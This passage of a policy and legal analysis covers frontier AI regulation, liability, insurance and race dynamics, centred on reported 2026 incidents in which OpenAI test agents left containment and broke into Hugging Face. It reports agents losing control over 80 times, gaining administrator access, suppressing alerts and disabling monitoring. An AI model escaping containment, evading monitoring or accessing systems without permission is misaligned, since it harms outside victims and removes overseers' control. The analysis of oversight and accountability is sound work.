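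The framework covers internal deployment only for risks that come from a model circumventing oversight, which resembles the wording of California's law. This limit seems to leave out the case of an employee who secretly uses an unreleased model to plan a hacking attack, because the model would be following its user's instructions rather than circumventing oversight.

OpenAI also writes in its framework that it "may" seek the views of outside experts, including independent evaluators. The EU's Code calls for outside evaluation unless an exception applies. OpenAI's wording doesn't commit it to outside evaluation, but the framework is only a summary, so this doesn't prove that the company does less than the Code calls for.

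OpenAI considers every six months whether to revise the risk report that it prepares under EU rules for its most capable models. It doesn't consider a revision necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This exception suits a company that releases models quickly, but customers may keep using the old model for much longer than a month.

### A model that nobody planned to release

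None of these laws clearly covered the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The EU's rules apply to models on the European market or heading for it, so they probably didn't cover this one, which OpenAI never meant to sell. New York's law had not taken effect. The executive order had created no duties, and officials had not finished the voluntary framework.

California's law came closest to covering the test. It required OpenAI to publish its approach to the risk that an internal model might escape oversight, and to send the state regular summaries of its assessments. But it did not require anyone outside the company to check the containment before the test began.

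It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in. The law's definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether the definition covers agents that broke into another company but injured nobody.

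Reports under SB 53 go to the state, though someone else may need them sooner. In the Medicare case, a report to a Sacramento office within 15 days would not by itself have helped the Australians running the portal. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require a company to tell the victim, but whether they apply generally depends on what data was taken, not on whether an AI model took it.

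### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has no penalties, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a conservative news site, quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

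- It will monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack other systems.
- An internal team will make sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and make sure the company acts on them.

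On paper, this goes further than SB 53 because it explicitly includes training and requires an outside auditor. At OpenAI, the board's committee hears about problems mainly from executives and staff. An auditor who reports to the committee could help by giving it a source that the chief executive does not employ.

The auditor's question is narrow, though, because a control can work as intended and still be inadequate. Before the break-in, an auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI's monitoring of coding work was working as intended, even though nobody was monitoring hundreds of agents in a research test.

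The companies also have a lot of freedom in how they carry out the promises. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document names no common auditor or testing method. The signatories plan to meet and develop standards together. OpenAI counts its four embedded evaluators towards the Accord, and they already have quite different tasks and access.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies later set some dates at a White House meeting on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Missing a date would be embarrassing, but the Accord sets no other consequence. According to the Accord, it may eventually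 make sense to turn the steps into law.

### Whether the law should set a minimum

Supporters of a legal minimum argue that it protects careful companies from careless ones. Suppose four extra weeks of testing would cost a developer $100 million if only it did the testing, because customers would go to its rival, but $20 million if both did. Each might welcome a law requiring both to do the extra testing, even though neither would do it alone.

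This is a good argument for rules about the amount or quality of testing. It supports the current American laws less well, because each developer writes its own framework. A careless company can still gain an advantage over a careful one by promising less. These laws do make the difference visible, which helps if customers, investors or journalists notice.

Some developers want more regulation. OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June 2026, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision for Congress. A company that makes such a proposal may sincerely want its rivals to test more, and it may also prefer one law that it helped to shape over several that it didn't.

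Delay is the most common objection. During a month's review, a hospital could go without a tool that would have found a flaw in its software. However, review may slow a developer's progress less than it seems to. If a company finishes a new model every four months and each one waits a month for review, customers get every model a month late, but the models still arrive four months apart. Delays to training, by contrast, add up if a regulator has to approve each step before the next can start.

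The objection about expertise is stronger. CAISI has had several leaders in a year, and its budget is smaller than the pay of some small teams of AI researchers. A regulator that doesn't understand the risks might approve a dangerous model or hold up a safe one. This is a reason to give the regulator more money and staff before giving it a veto. The objection applies less to reporting duties, which mostly require a regulator to read, ask questions and notice when a company has broken its word.

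Foreign rivals complicate any national rule. If American developers had to delay releases while Chinese developers did not, the Chinese developers would gain some ground, though a one-month delay would not erase a six-month lead. The EU and California also apply their rules to foreign companies that do business there, so a Chinese developer that wants those customers should face the same duties. The law has much less power over a foreign developer that only posts a model's weights for anyone to download.

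#### States and Congress

In the US, the debate over what the law should require has also become a debate over whether states or the federal government should write it. The federal government has tried to stop states from making their own rules, even though there is no federal law to replace them.

In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state frontier AI bill written by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. It had passed a House committee without opposition, then died in the Senate.

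Another profile by the same outlet, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), describes a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no power to eliminate state laws. None of the federal actions so far has been a statute.

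The industry's case for a single national law is partly about money. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in judging what safety testing costs a handful of frontier developers, especially now that California's and New York's laws are so similar.

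The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The version introduced in July 2026 would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, outlined a change that would make the federal requirements a minimum and allow stronger state laws.

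Fiefia, Schruers and Butler debated federal preemption of state AI laws in Washington in December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). All three wanted more oversight of AI. Schruers warned that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses, which is true of many AI laws but not of those that exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, which is sensible if it acts on them.

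That may become more likely after the November 2026 elections, which gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But they think states may move faster than Congress, where some incoming committee leaders are already defending their committees' jurisdiction.

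### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

People who want frontier models to require government approval often cite aircraft as a precedent. An airliner can't carry paying passengers until a regulator has certified its design. The manufacturer has to show that the aircraft meets detailed public standards, and the regulator can ground it later if something goes wrong.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leaves many checks to the manufacturer's employees. Some engineers paid by Boeing assess its designs on the agency's behalf. The FAA does this because it lacks the staff to check everything, and because the people who know most about a new aircraft usually work for the company that designed it. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to AI.

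Boeing rushed to develop the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. Larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. The software could act on a reading from a single faulty sensor. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

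A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information, that the FAA had supervised it poorly, and that letting Boeing employees do checks for the FAA had created conflicts of interest. The committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did these checks reported undue pressure. Congress then gave the FAA more control over who does this work and made it an offence for a manufacturer to interfere with the people doing it.

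The Boeing case suggests that requiring approval before release may not solve the problem. Boeing had to satisfy a regulator with far more experience and money than CAISI, and a commercial race still affected what that regulator knew. A frontier AI regulator would also depend on developers for information unless it had its own testers, access to developers' internal records, and a safe way for their employees to speak to it.

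But AI developers have to do much less than Boeing did. Boeing's engineers checked the aircraft against government standards. Under American law, an AI developer largely writes its own standard, checks its own model against it and decides whether the result is good enough. The Boeing employees who did the FAA's checks had a formal duty to the agency as well as to their employer. Safety staff at an AI company have no such duty to a public body, though a legislature could create one.

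Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of the second crash, and in the US it stayed grounded for 20 months. The European Commission could similarly suspend access in Europe to a model that runs on its developer's machines. But nobody can withdraw a model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded, so any check that matters for such a model has to come before release.

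## Who answers in court for harm

People harmed by a frontier model can sue its developer, whether or not anyone tested the model first. A developer that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it, so liability (the legal duty to pay for harm) could restore some of the incentive to test that developers lose when they race to release first.

Suppose another round of testing would delay a release and cost the developer $500 million in lost sales. It would also cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster, such as a cyberattack that shuts down several countries' payment systems, from 1% to 0.2%. The expected harm would fall from $1 billion to $200 million. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would wait, because the delay would save it an average of $800 million and cost it $500 million.

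But a company can't lose more than it has. If this developer is worth $40 billion, a disaster costs its owners $40 billion and leaves the other $60 billion in losses to the victims. Waiting therefore saves the owners only 0.8% of $40 billion, or $320 million. That is less than the $500 million cost of the delay, so they release the model.

In law, someone is judgment-proof if they can't pay what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such people have too little reason to be careful or to buy insurance, and too much reason to take up dangerous activities.

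The largest developers have much more than $40 billion to lose. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports that Anthropic would be worth about $1.4 trillion at the top of its IPO price range. On paper, it could pay for a $100 billion disaster. But that value depends on investors' expectations of profit, which a disaster could destroy overnight. Anthropic has also committed roughly $518 billion for computing capacity, so its suppliers might compete with the victims for whatever money was left. A start-up that runs on investors' money and gives away its model's weights has much less to lose.

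### What a claimant has to prove

Three kinds of claim bear most directly on safety testing. The table describes them in general terms, and the details vary between American states.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Where testing comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed the claimant reasonable care and did not take it, and this caused the harm | The claimant has to show that a careful developer would have tested more, or acted on the results |
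| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | The activity was unusually dangerous even when done carefully, and that danger caused the harm | The claimant does not have to find any fault in the testing |
| Public nuisance | The developer substantially and unreasonably interfered with something the public has a right to | Poor testing or containment can make the interference unreasonable |

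#### Negligence

In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that reasonable care requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. In the example above, the delay costs $500 million and prevents an average of $800 million in harm, so a court that knew these figures would call an early release negligent. A real court would have to choose between experts whose estimates of the chance of disaster might range from 1% to one in a million.

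In the Northgate example, a court ordered the company to pay for the attack on the town's water. Under a negligence rule, the town would have had to prove that a reasonable developer would have tested the model in Portuguese. It would also have had to show that the test would have revealed the weakness, and that Northgate would then have fixed it or held the model back. Northgate could have answered that people speak thousands of languages and no company can test a model in all of them.

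Even if the town won, a restaurant that had to close for two days might get nothing, because California courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. In 2019, the state's supreme court applied this rule to businesses that lost customers after a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. A developer protected by this rule would pay for only part of the harm it caused, so it would have less reason to test.

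#### Strict liability

American courts apply strict liability to activities such as blasting, so a company that blasts rock near houses must pay for broken windows however careful it was. If the same rule covered frontier AI experiments, Hugging Face would not have had to show what OpenAI's staff missed.

When courts decide whether to impose strict liability, they consider, among other things, whether reasonable care could have removed most of the danger. The easier a harm was to prevent, the more it looks like ordinary carelessness, which weakens a claimant's argument for strict liability. In several of the 2026 incidents, a routine check should have found the open internet connection. Strict liability fits better where a model does something that no available test would have revealed. American courts don't seem to have applied it to AI development yet.

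An advantage of strict liability is that a court doesn't need to know how much testing is enough. But negligence can give a company with limited assets more reason to be careful. Suppose a court would treat the $500 million delay as reasonable care. Under negligence, a developer that waits owes nothing even if the disaster happens anyway, so it will wait if it could otherwise lose more than $50 billion. Under strict liability, it would still have to pay if the disaster happened after the delay, which has a 0.2% chance, so waiting makes sense only if it could lose more than $62.5 billion. The $40 billion company releases early under both rules.

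#### Public nuisance

Blocking a road or polluting a river is a typical public nuisance. Governments can ask a court to stop the nuisance without waiting for every victim to suffer a loss and sue.

In a nuisance case, California courts weigh the harm against the social value of the conduct. That makes safety testing an unusual subject for such a claim, because the test that let models into Hugging Face was meant to measure how dangerous they were. OpenAI can argue that the public benefits from such tests. The state can reply that a better-contained test would provide the same benefit, which seems right for most of the 2026 incidents. The reply is less clearly right when a test needs internet access to be realistic.

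### When every competitor tests too little

Following industry custom helps a defendant in a negligence case, but it isn't a complete defence. The best-known American example involves two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm in 1928. Neither had a working radio to pick up the weather warning, and most tug owners didn't supply radios. In 1932 an appeals court, with Hand again writing the opinion, held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

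Under the tugboat rule, a court can decide that five developers who each tested for a week should all have tested for a month. This is important in a race because, if custom were a complete defence, each developer could escape liability by testing as little as its rivals, and every cut in testing would lower the legal standard for all of them.

In practice, judges and juries will probably rely heavily on what other developers do, because they have little else to compare a developer's conduct with. That can also work against a careless company. If four developers check for open internet connections before every hacking test and the fifth does not, a claimant can easily argue that the fifth was negligent. Precautions that one developer adopts after an accident, such as OpenAI's new monitoring system, may therefore gradually become the minimum that courts expect of the others.

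A company's own safety policy can also serve as evidence. A claimant who shows that a developer skipped a test it had promised doesn't have to persuade the court that the test was a good idea, because the promise suggests the developer thought it was. However, this risk may lead a company's lawyers to advise it to promise less.

### California's complaint against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, mainly over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and the company, OpenAI Group PBC. Its claims are allegations, and IBTimes UK reported in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) that no court had ruled on them.

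California makes two claims against OpenAI. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and let agents get into other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is that OpenAI's unsafe development, training and testing are a public nuisance. Neither claim requires the state to show that OpenAI sold anyone a dangerous product, so both can cover a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

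According to the complaint, the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. The state attributes this to a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models.

OpenAI's own report on the break-in supports part of this account, since staff had noticed earlier warning signs. The alleged preference for speed is harder to establish from public information. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages, which could show whether managers were worried about a schedule.

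The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The number alone isn't evidence that the other incidents were equally serious, though his wording could suggest it. The complaint also says that agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and got administrator-level access to critical systems.

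Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models get harder to supervise as they become more capable.

#### What the state wants

California asks the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property it gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation and held both named defendants responsible, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted a misleading statement as one violation for each of a million customers, one defendant could owe up to $2.5 billion. OpenAI's profit from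 a research model it never sold is also hard to determine.

A court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices could matter more than the money. For example, the court could require the company to prove that a test environment is sealed before putting a model in it. A judge would then have to decide what counts as proof, and might need to revise the order as models and test methods changed.

#### OpenAI's reply

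OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He promised it would keep working with the attorney general's office.

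Pusateri is right that other developers' models attacked outsiders during tests. The tugboat case suggests that this would not be enough as a legal defence, because a careless practice doesn't become reasonable when several companies share it. His point is a better objection to suing only one company, because if only OpenAI has to test more slowly, its most careless rival could gain the most.

The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office said the company had not answered its detailed questions. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI did give the state a figure for its losses of control, which the state used in the lawsuit. Other developers might conclude that it is safer to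 keep fewer records, although California also criticises OpenAI for withholding information.

Bonta repeated in his newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The case was then six days old, and the press had reported no formal answer from OpenAI in court.

### Lawsuits that ask a court to stop development

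A group of nonprofits sued four days before California did and asked for much more. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the proposed ban would cover any system more capable than the developer's best current model.

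The nonprofits rely on the same Unfair Competition Law as California. But private claimants under that law must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, a requirement that doesn't apply to the attorney general. The nonprofits' main fear is a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so they may lose before any judge considers whether the companies test enough. If they won, the judge would have to decide whether a model that was better at programming but worse at chemistry counted as more capable.

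Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users. In September the state asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending when the nonprofits sued. Eight other states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached people to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values. The states first sued over a chatbot already in use, where injured people are much easier to identify, but they are now also seeking limits on models that customers have never seen.

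### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are orders to produce evidence before any lawsuit. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages. The demands cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing material and privacy policies. An unnamed source told Curi that the agency would later send demands to outside AI organisations and planned to make top executives testify.

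CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) also reported the demands, and Anthropic disclosed one to investors. An investigation does not mean either company broke the law.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for what their agents do. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports that he objects to describing agents as if they had escaped control and had their own desires, and says reviews have shown them carrying out instructions. His description only partly fits the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI told its agents to solve hacking tasks but nobody told them to break into another company. OpenAI can still be responsible for giving them the task without adequate containment.

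California has already limited the defence that Ferguson dislikes. Under a state law that Athrappully describes, a developer can't defend itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but it can still argue that something else caused the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it.

Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson took a narrower view of developers' responsibility in 2024. The FTC had acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson dissented, arguing that an unfair practice must cause substantial injury that people cannot avoid, and that the agency overreached by penalising a developer for what others might do with a general-purpose tool. That reasoning could protect a developer whose customer uses a model for hacking. It gives much less protection to a developer whose own test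 results in an attack on a stranger, because no customer was involved and the victim could hardly have avoided the attack.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can seek an order governing the company's future conduct, then fines if the company violates it. FTC orders about data security often last 20 years and require regular outside assessments, so a similar order about containment could outlast many generations of models. But if the FTC relies on deception, it would have an easier case against a developer that advertised strong safeguards than against one that promised nothing.

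### Harm that is hard to trace or too large to repair

Victims will sometimes have trouble proving that a model caused their harm. An attack during a test may leave detailed records, though mostly on the developer's computers. If a criminal uses a released model, the developer can argue that the criminal would have found the same instructions in a textbook or a rival's model. If this argument succeeded in half of all cases, the developer in the first example would expect waiting to save it $400 million instead of $800 million, and would release early even if it could pay for the whole disaster.

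As more developers release models with weak safeguards, each can more easily argue that its own model made no difference because a rival's could have been used instead. Courts have sometimes divided liability among several companies when a victim couldn't identify which one caused the harm, but they don't do this routinely.

Liability can also discourage developers from testing for dangers. If a test reveals a serious flaw, a claimant can later use the written results to show that the company knew about it. A company that never ran the test can say it was unaware. Negligence law partly corrects for this because it also covers what a company should have known. But it is harder to prove that a company should have run a particular test than to produce an email in which an engineer described the result.

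Courts also work much more slowly than AI developers. In a leading public nuisance case, a California county sued paint manufacturers in 2000 over lead paint in homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. A frontier model may be out of date within months, and the engineers who skipped a test may have changed jobs before a court decides whether they should have run it. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but needs a reason to believe that the claimant will probably win.

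No court award could compensate the victims of the worst disasters. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should use smaller accidents to make developers pay for the larger risks they took. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation. For example, a careless test might have a 1% chance of doing $10 million of damage and a one in 100,000 chance of doing $1 trillion. The larger harm is far more than the developer could pay, but it averages $10 million per test. If a court added $1 billion to the award each time the smaller accident happened, the developer would have to take that $10 million into account.

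The proposal would make companies attend to near misses, which are much more common than catastrophes. But the award in this example is 100 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. A legislature could change some of these rules, though the Supreme Court based its limit on the Constitution.

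### What insurance covers

Insurance can pay for harm beyond what a developer could pay for itself, and it can also reward testing. If a policy pays up to $10 billion and the chance of disaster is 1%, the insurer needs an average of at least $100 million in premiums. If another round of testing cuts the chance to 0.2%, that minimum falls to $20 million. The insurer could offer the developer most of the $80 million difference as a discount, and could refuse to cover a company that skips the test. The discount would offset only part of a delay that costs $500 million.

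To set such a price, the insurer needs to know how much the test reduces the risk. Fire insurers can study thousands of past fires, but insurers of frontier AI have few past losses to study. If they charge careful and careless developers the same premium, insurance can weaken the incentive to test, because the insurer pays for part of the harm.

Many insurers would rather not cover harm from AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for American general liability policies by mid-2026. Older policies that don't mention AI may still cover AI accidents, although their cyberattack exclusions can also rule out coverage. Some AI-specific policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose. Such a policy might not cover an experimental model, and would be even less likely to cover one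 that left its test environment and attacked another company.

Anthropic told prospective investors in an October 2026 filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also warned that delaying a model for more testing could harm its competitive position. The filing shows that Anthropic counts both a catastrophe and a testing delay as business risks, but not how likely it considers either, because lawyers list every risk they can think of in such filings.

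A loss far smaller than a catastrophe can exceed a developer's insurance. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. These may reassure customers and give Anthropic more reason to be careful, but they protect others only up to the amount Anthropic can pay.

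The US faced a similar problem with nuclear power, where a single accident could bankrupt an operator and no insurer would cover the worst case. Nuclear operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident at any reactor exceeds that cover, they must all contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at roughly that amount. The shared fund gives each operator a financial reason to care how safely the others run their reactors. A similar scheme for frontier AI could give developers the same incentive, but if it had a similar cap, the public would bear most of the cost of a $100 billion disaster.

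## Common rules for all competitors

Courts and insurers put pressure on one developer at a time. If that developer slows down in response, its rivals may carry on, leaving the public in much the same danger. Sam Altman said in July that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI later complained in *People must remain in control of the future* that it had to make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

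A common rule is a limit or duty that binds all competing developers. It could let each slow down without falling behind. But someone would have to set the rule, check that everyone follows it, and act against any developer that doesn't.

### What one developer achieves alone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare a race between developers with development under a common rule. In the model, three developers compete from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research (which makes models more powerful) and safety research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so each developer chooses only how to split the rest between customers and capability research.

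A developer that arrives early profits sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize, such as market leadership. A developer a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time, instead of a third of the time. But a catastrophe at any of the three destroys the value of all three developers. Slower research makes a catastrophe less likely because safety knowledge has more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive.

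Gan measures danger as a hazard that adds up month by month. A total hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe, which is the chance Gan assumes for a race at full speed. In a race, a developer accepts one more month of delay only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *V* is how much the total hazard would fall if every developer took a month longer, *N* is the number of developers, and *r* is the monthly discount rate. The strength of the contest is *κ*, which measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain.

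With Gan's figures (*N* = 3, *r* = 0.0025, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5), the right-hand side is 0.0825. Arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25% to a developer because it gets its money sooner, and another 2.5% because it is more likely to win the prize. A delay by one developer reduces the hazard by only a third as much as a delay by all three, so *V* has to be three times the 2.75% total. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, a month's delay by everyone would have to cut it to below 73% before a racing developer would accept the delay. Under a common rule, a cut to about 74.9% is enough because the delay doesn't change anyone's odds of winning.

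The table shows what happens when Gan removes the contest for the prize, the tendency to ignore part of the danger, or both.

| What developers take into account | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving first helps win the prize, and each counts a third of the danger its research adds | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving first helps win the prize, but each counts all the danger its research adds | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
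| Arriving first doesn't affect the prize, and each counts a third of the danger | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the same research share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(Gan's formula for arrival dates gives the 37 months, which the paper doesn't list.)

The two incentives together produce a much stronger race than either does alone, because each developer then weighs all of its own gain from speed against only part of the danger. Removing the contest achieves 91% of the common rule's reduction in risk, but only 39% if developers already count all the danger their research adds. The average of the two figures is 65%.

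If one developer alone cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, because they are still racing each other. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't hold in the model either, because each could gain by speeding up again.

The White House Accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model because it requires safety controls and audits but lets developers choose their speed, and arriving first is worth as much as before. The Accord could still reduce the danger by leading developers to do more safety research. If all three developers raised the share of computing power they put into safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, because they would also raise the share for capability research to 75%. With the same safety share and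 a common limit on research, the chance would be 4%.

Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which developers publish every capability finding at once. Nobody can then get ahead, and developers slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Real developers keep some findings private and publish others late. Publication would also help foreign rivals and people who want to misuse AI, neither of whom is in the model.

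### What the figures depend on

Gan's figures describe an assumed scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months, the 75% chance and the three developers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, then adjusts the strength of the contest until the model produces that share. The model is therefore a possible explanation for such a race, but not evidence that developers are in one.

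The next table shows how the results change with some of the inputs.

| Assumption | Length of the race | Length under a common rule | Chance of catastrophe in the race | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 18 months | 69 months | 75% | 6% |
| The danger at full speed is 25% | 18 months | 48 months | 25% | 4% |
| The period lasts 36 months at full speed | 36 months | 84 months | 75% | 4% |
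| A head start matters half as much | 29 months | 69 months | 49% | 6% |
| There are two developers | 28 months | 69 months | 53% | 6% |
| Safety knowledge builds up 25% faster | 17 months | 58 months | 66% | 5% |

(The 48, 17 and 58 months again follow from Gan's formula.)

A common rule lowers the risk in every row, but the reason developers race depends on the assumed danger. When that danger is 25%, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average, and developers' neglect of the danger to others explains the rest. Below about 12%, developers would race at least as fast as Gan assumes even without a contest for a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those surveys don't ask specifically about a race at full speed.

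The benefit of slowing down depends most on whether safety researchers learn enough in the extra time. If they learned nothing, a slower pace would only expose the world to dangerous AI for longer, so in the model racing developers wouldn't choose to slow down and a common rule wouldn't require it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that researchers would learn something. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because AI models then couldn't deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way. Today's models can do both, so researchers can study the behaviour that worries them. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

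The extra time would also delay any benefits of better models. Amodei accepts this drawback and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Gan's common rule maximises the developers' expected earnings and leaves out customers and the people a catastrophe would hurt. Including medical benefits would favour a faster pace and including public harm a slower one, so the 69 months aren't an estimate of what would be best for society. A delay of about four years would also be politically difficult. If the common rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would fall to only 47%.

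Gan also assumes that each developer's computing power doubles every six months regardless of what the developer does. On the slow path, companies that spend almost nothing on making better models would therefore increase their computing power roughly 2,900 times over 69 months. This is odd, because their investors might well stop paying for new chips, which would slow progress further.

### When two rivals can slow down without a rule

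In Gan's model, developers choose one pace at the start and can't respond to each other later. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, and finds that self-interested rivals can sometimes hold back without a government making them.

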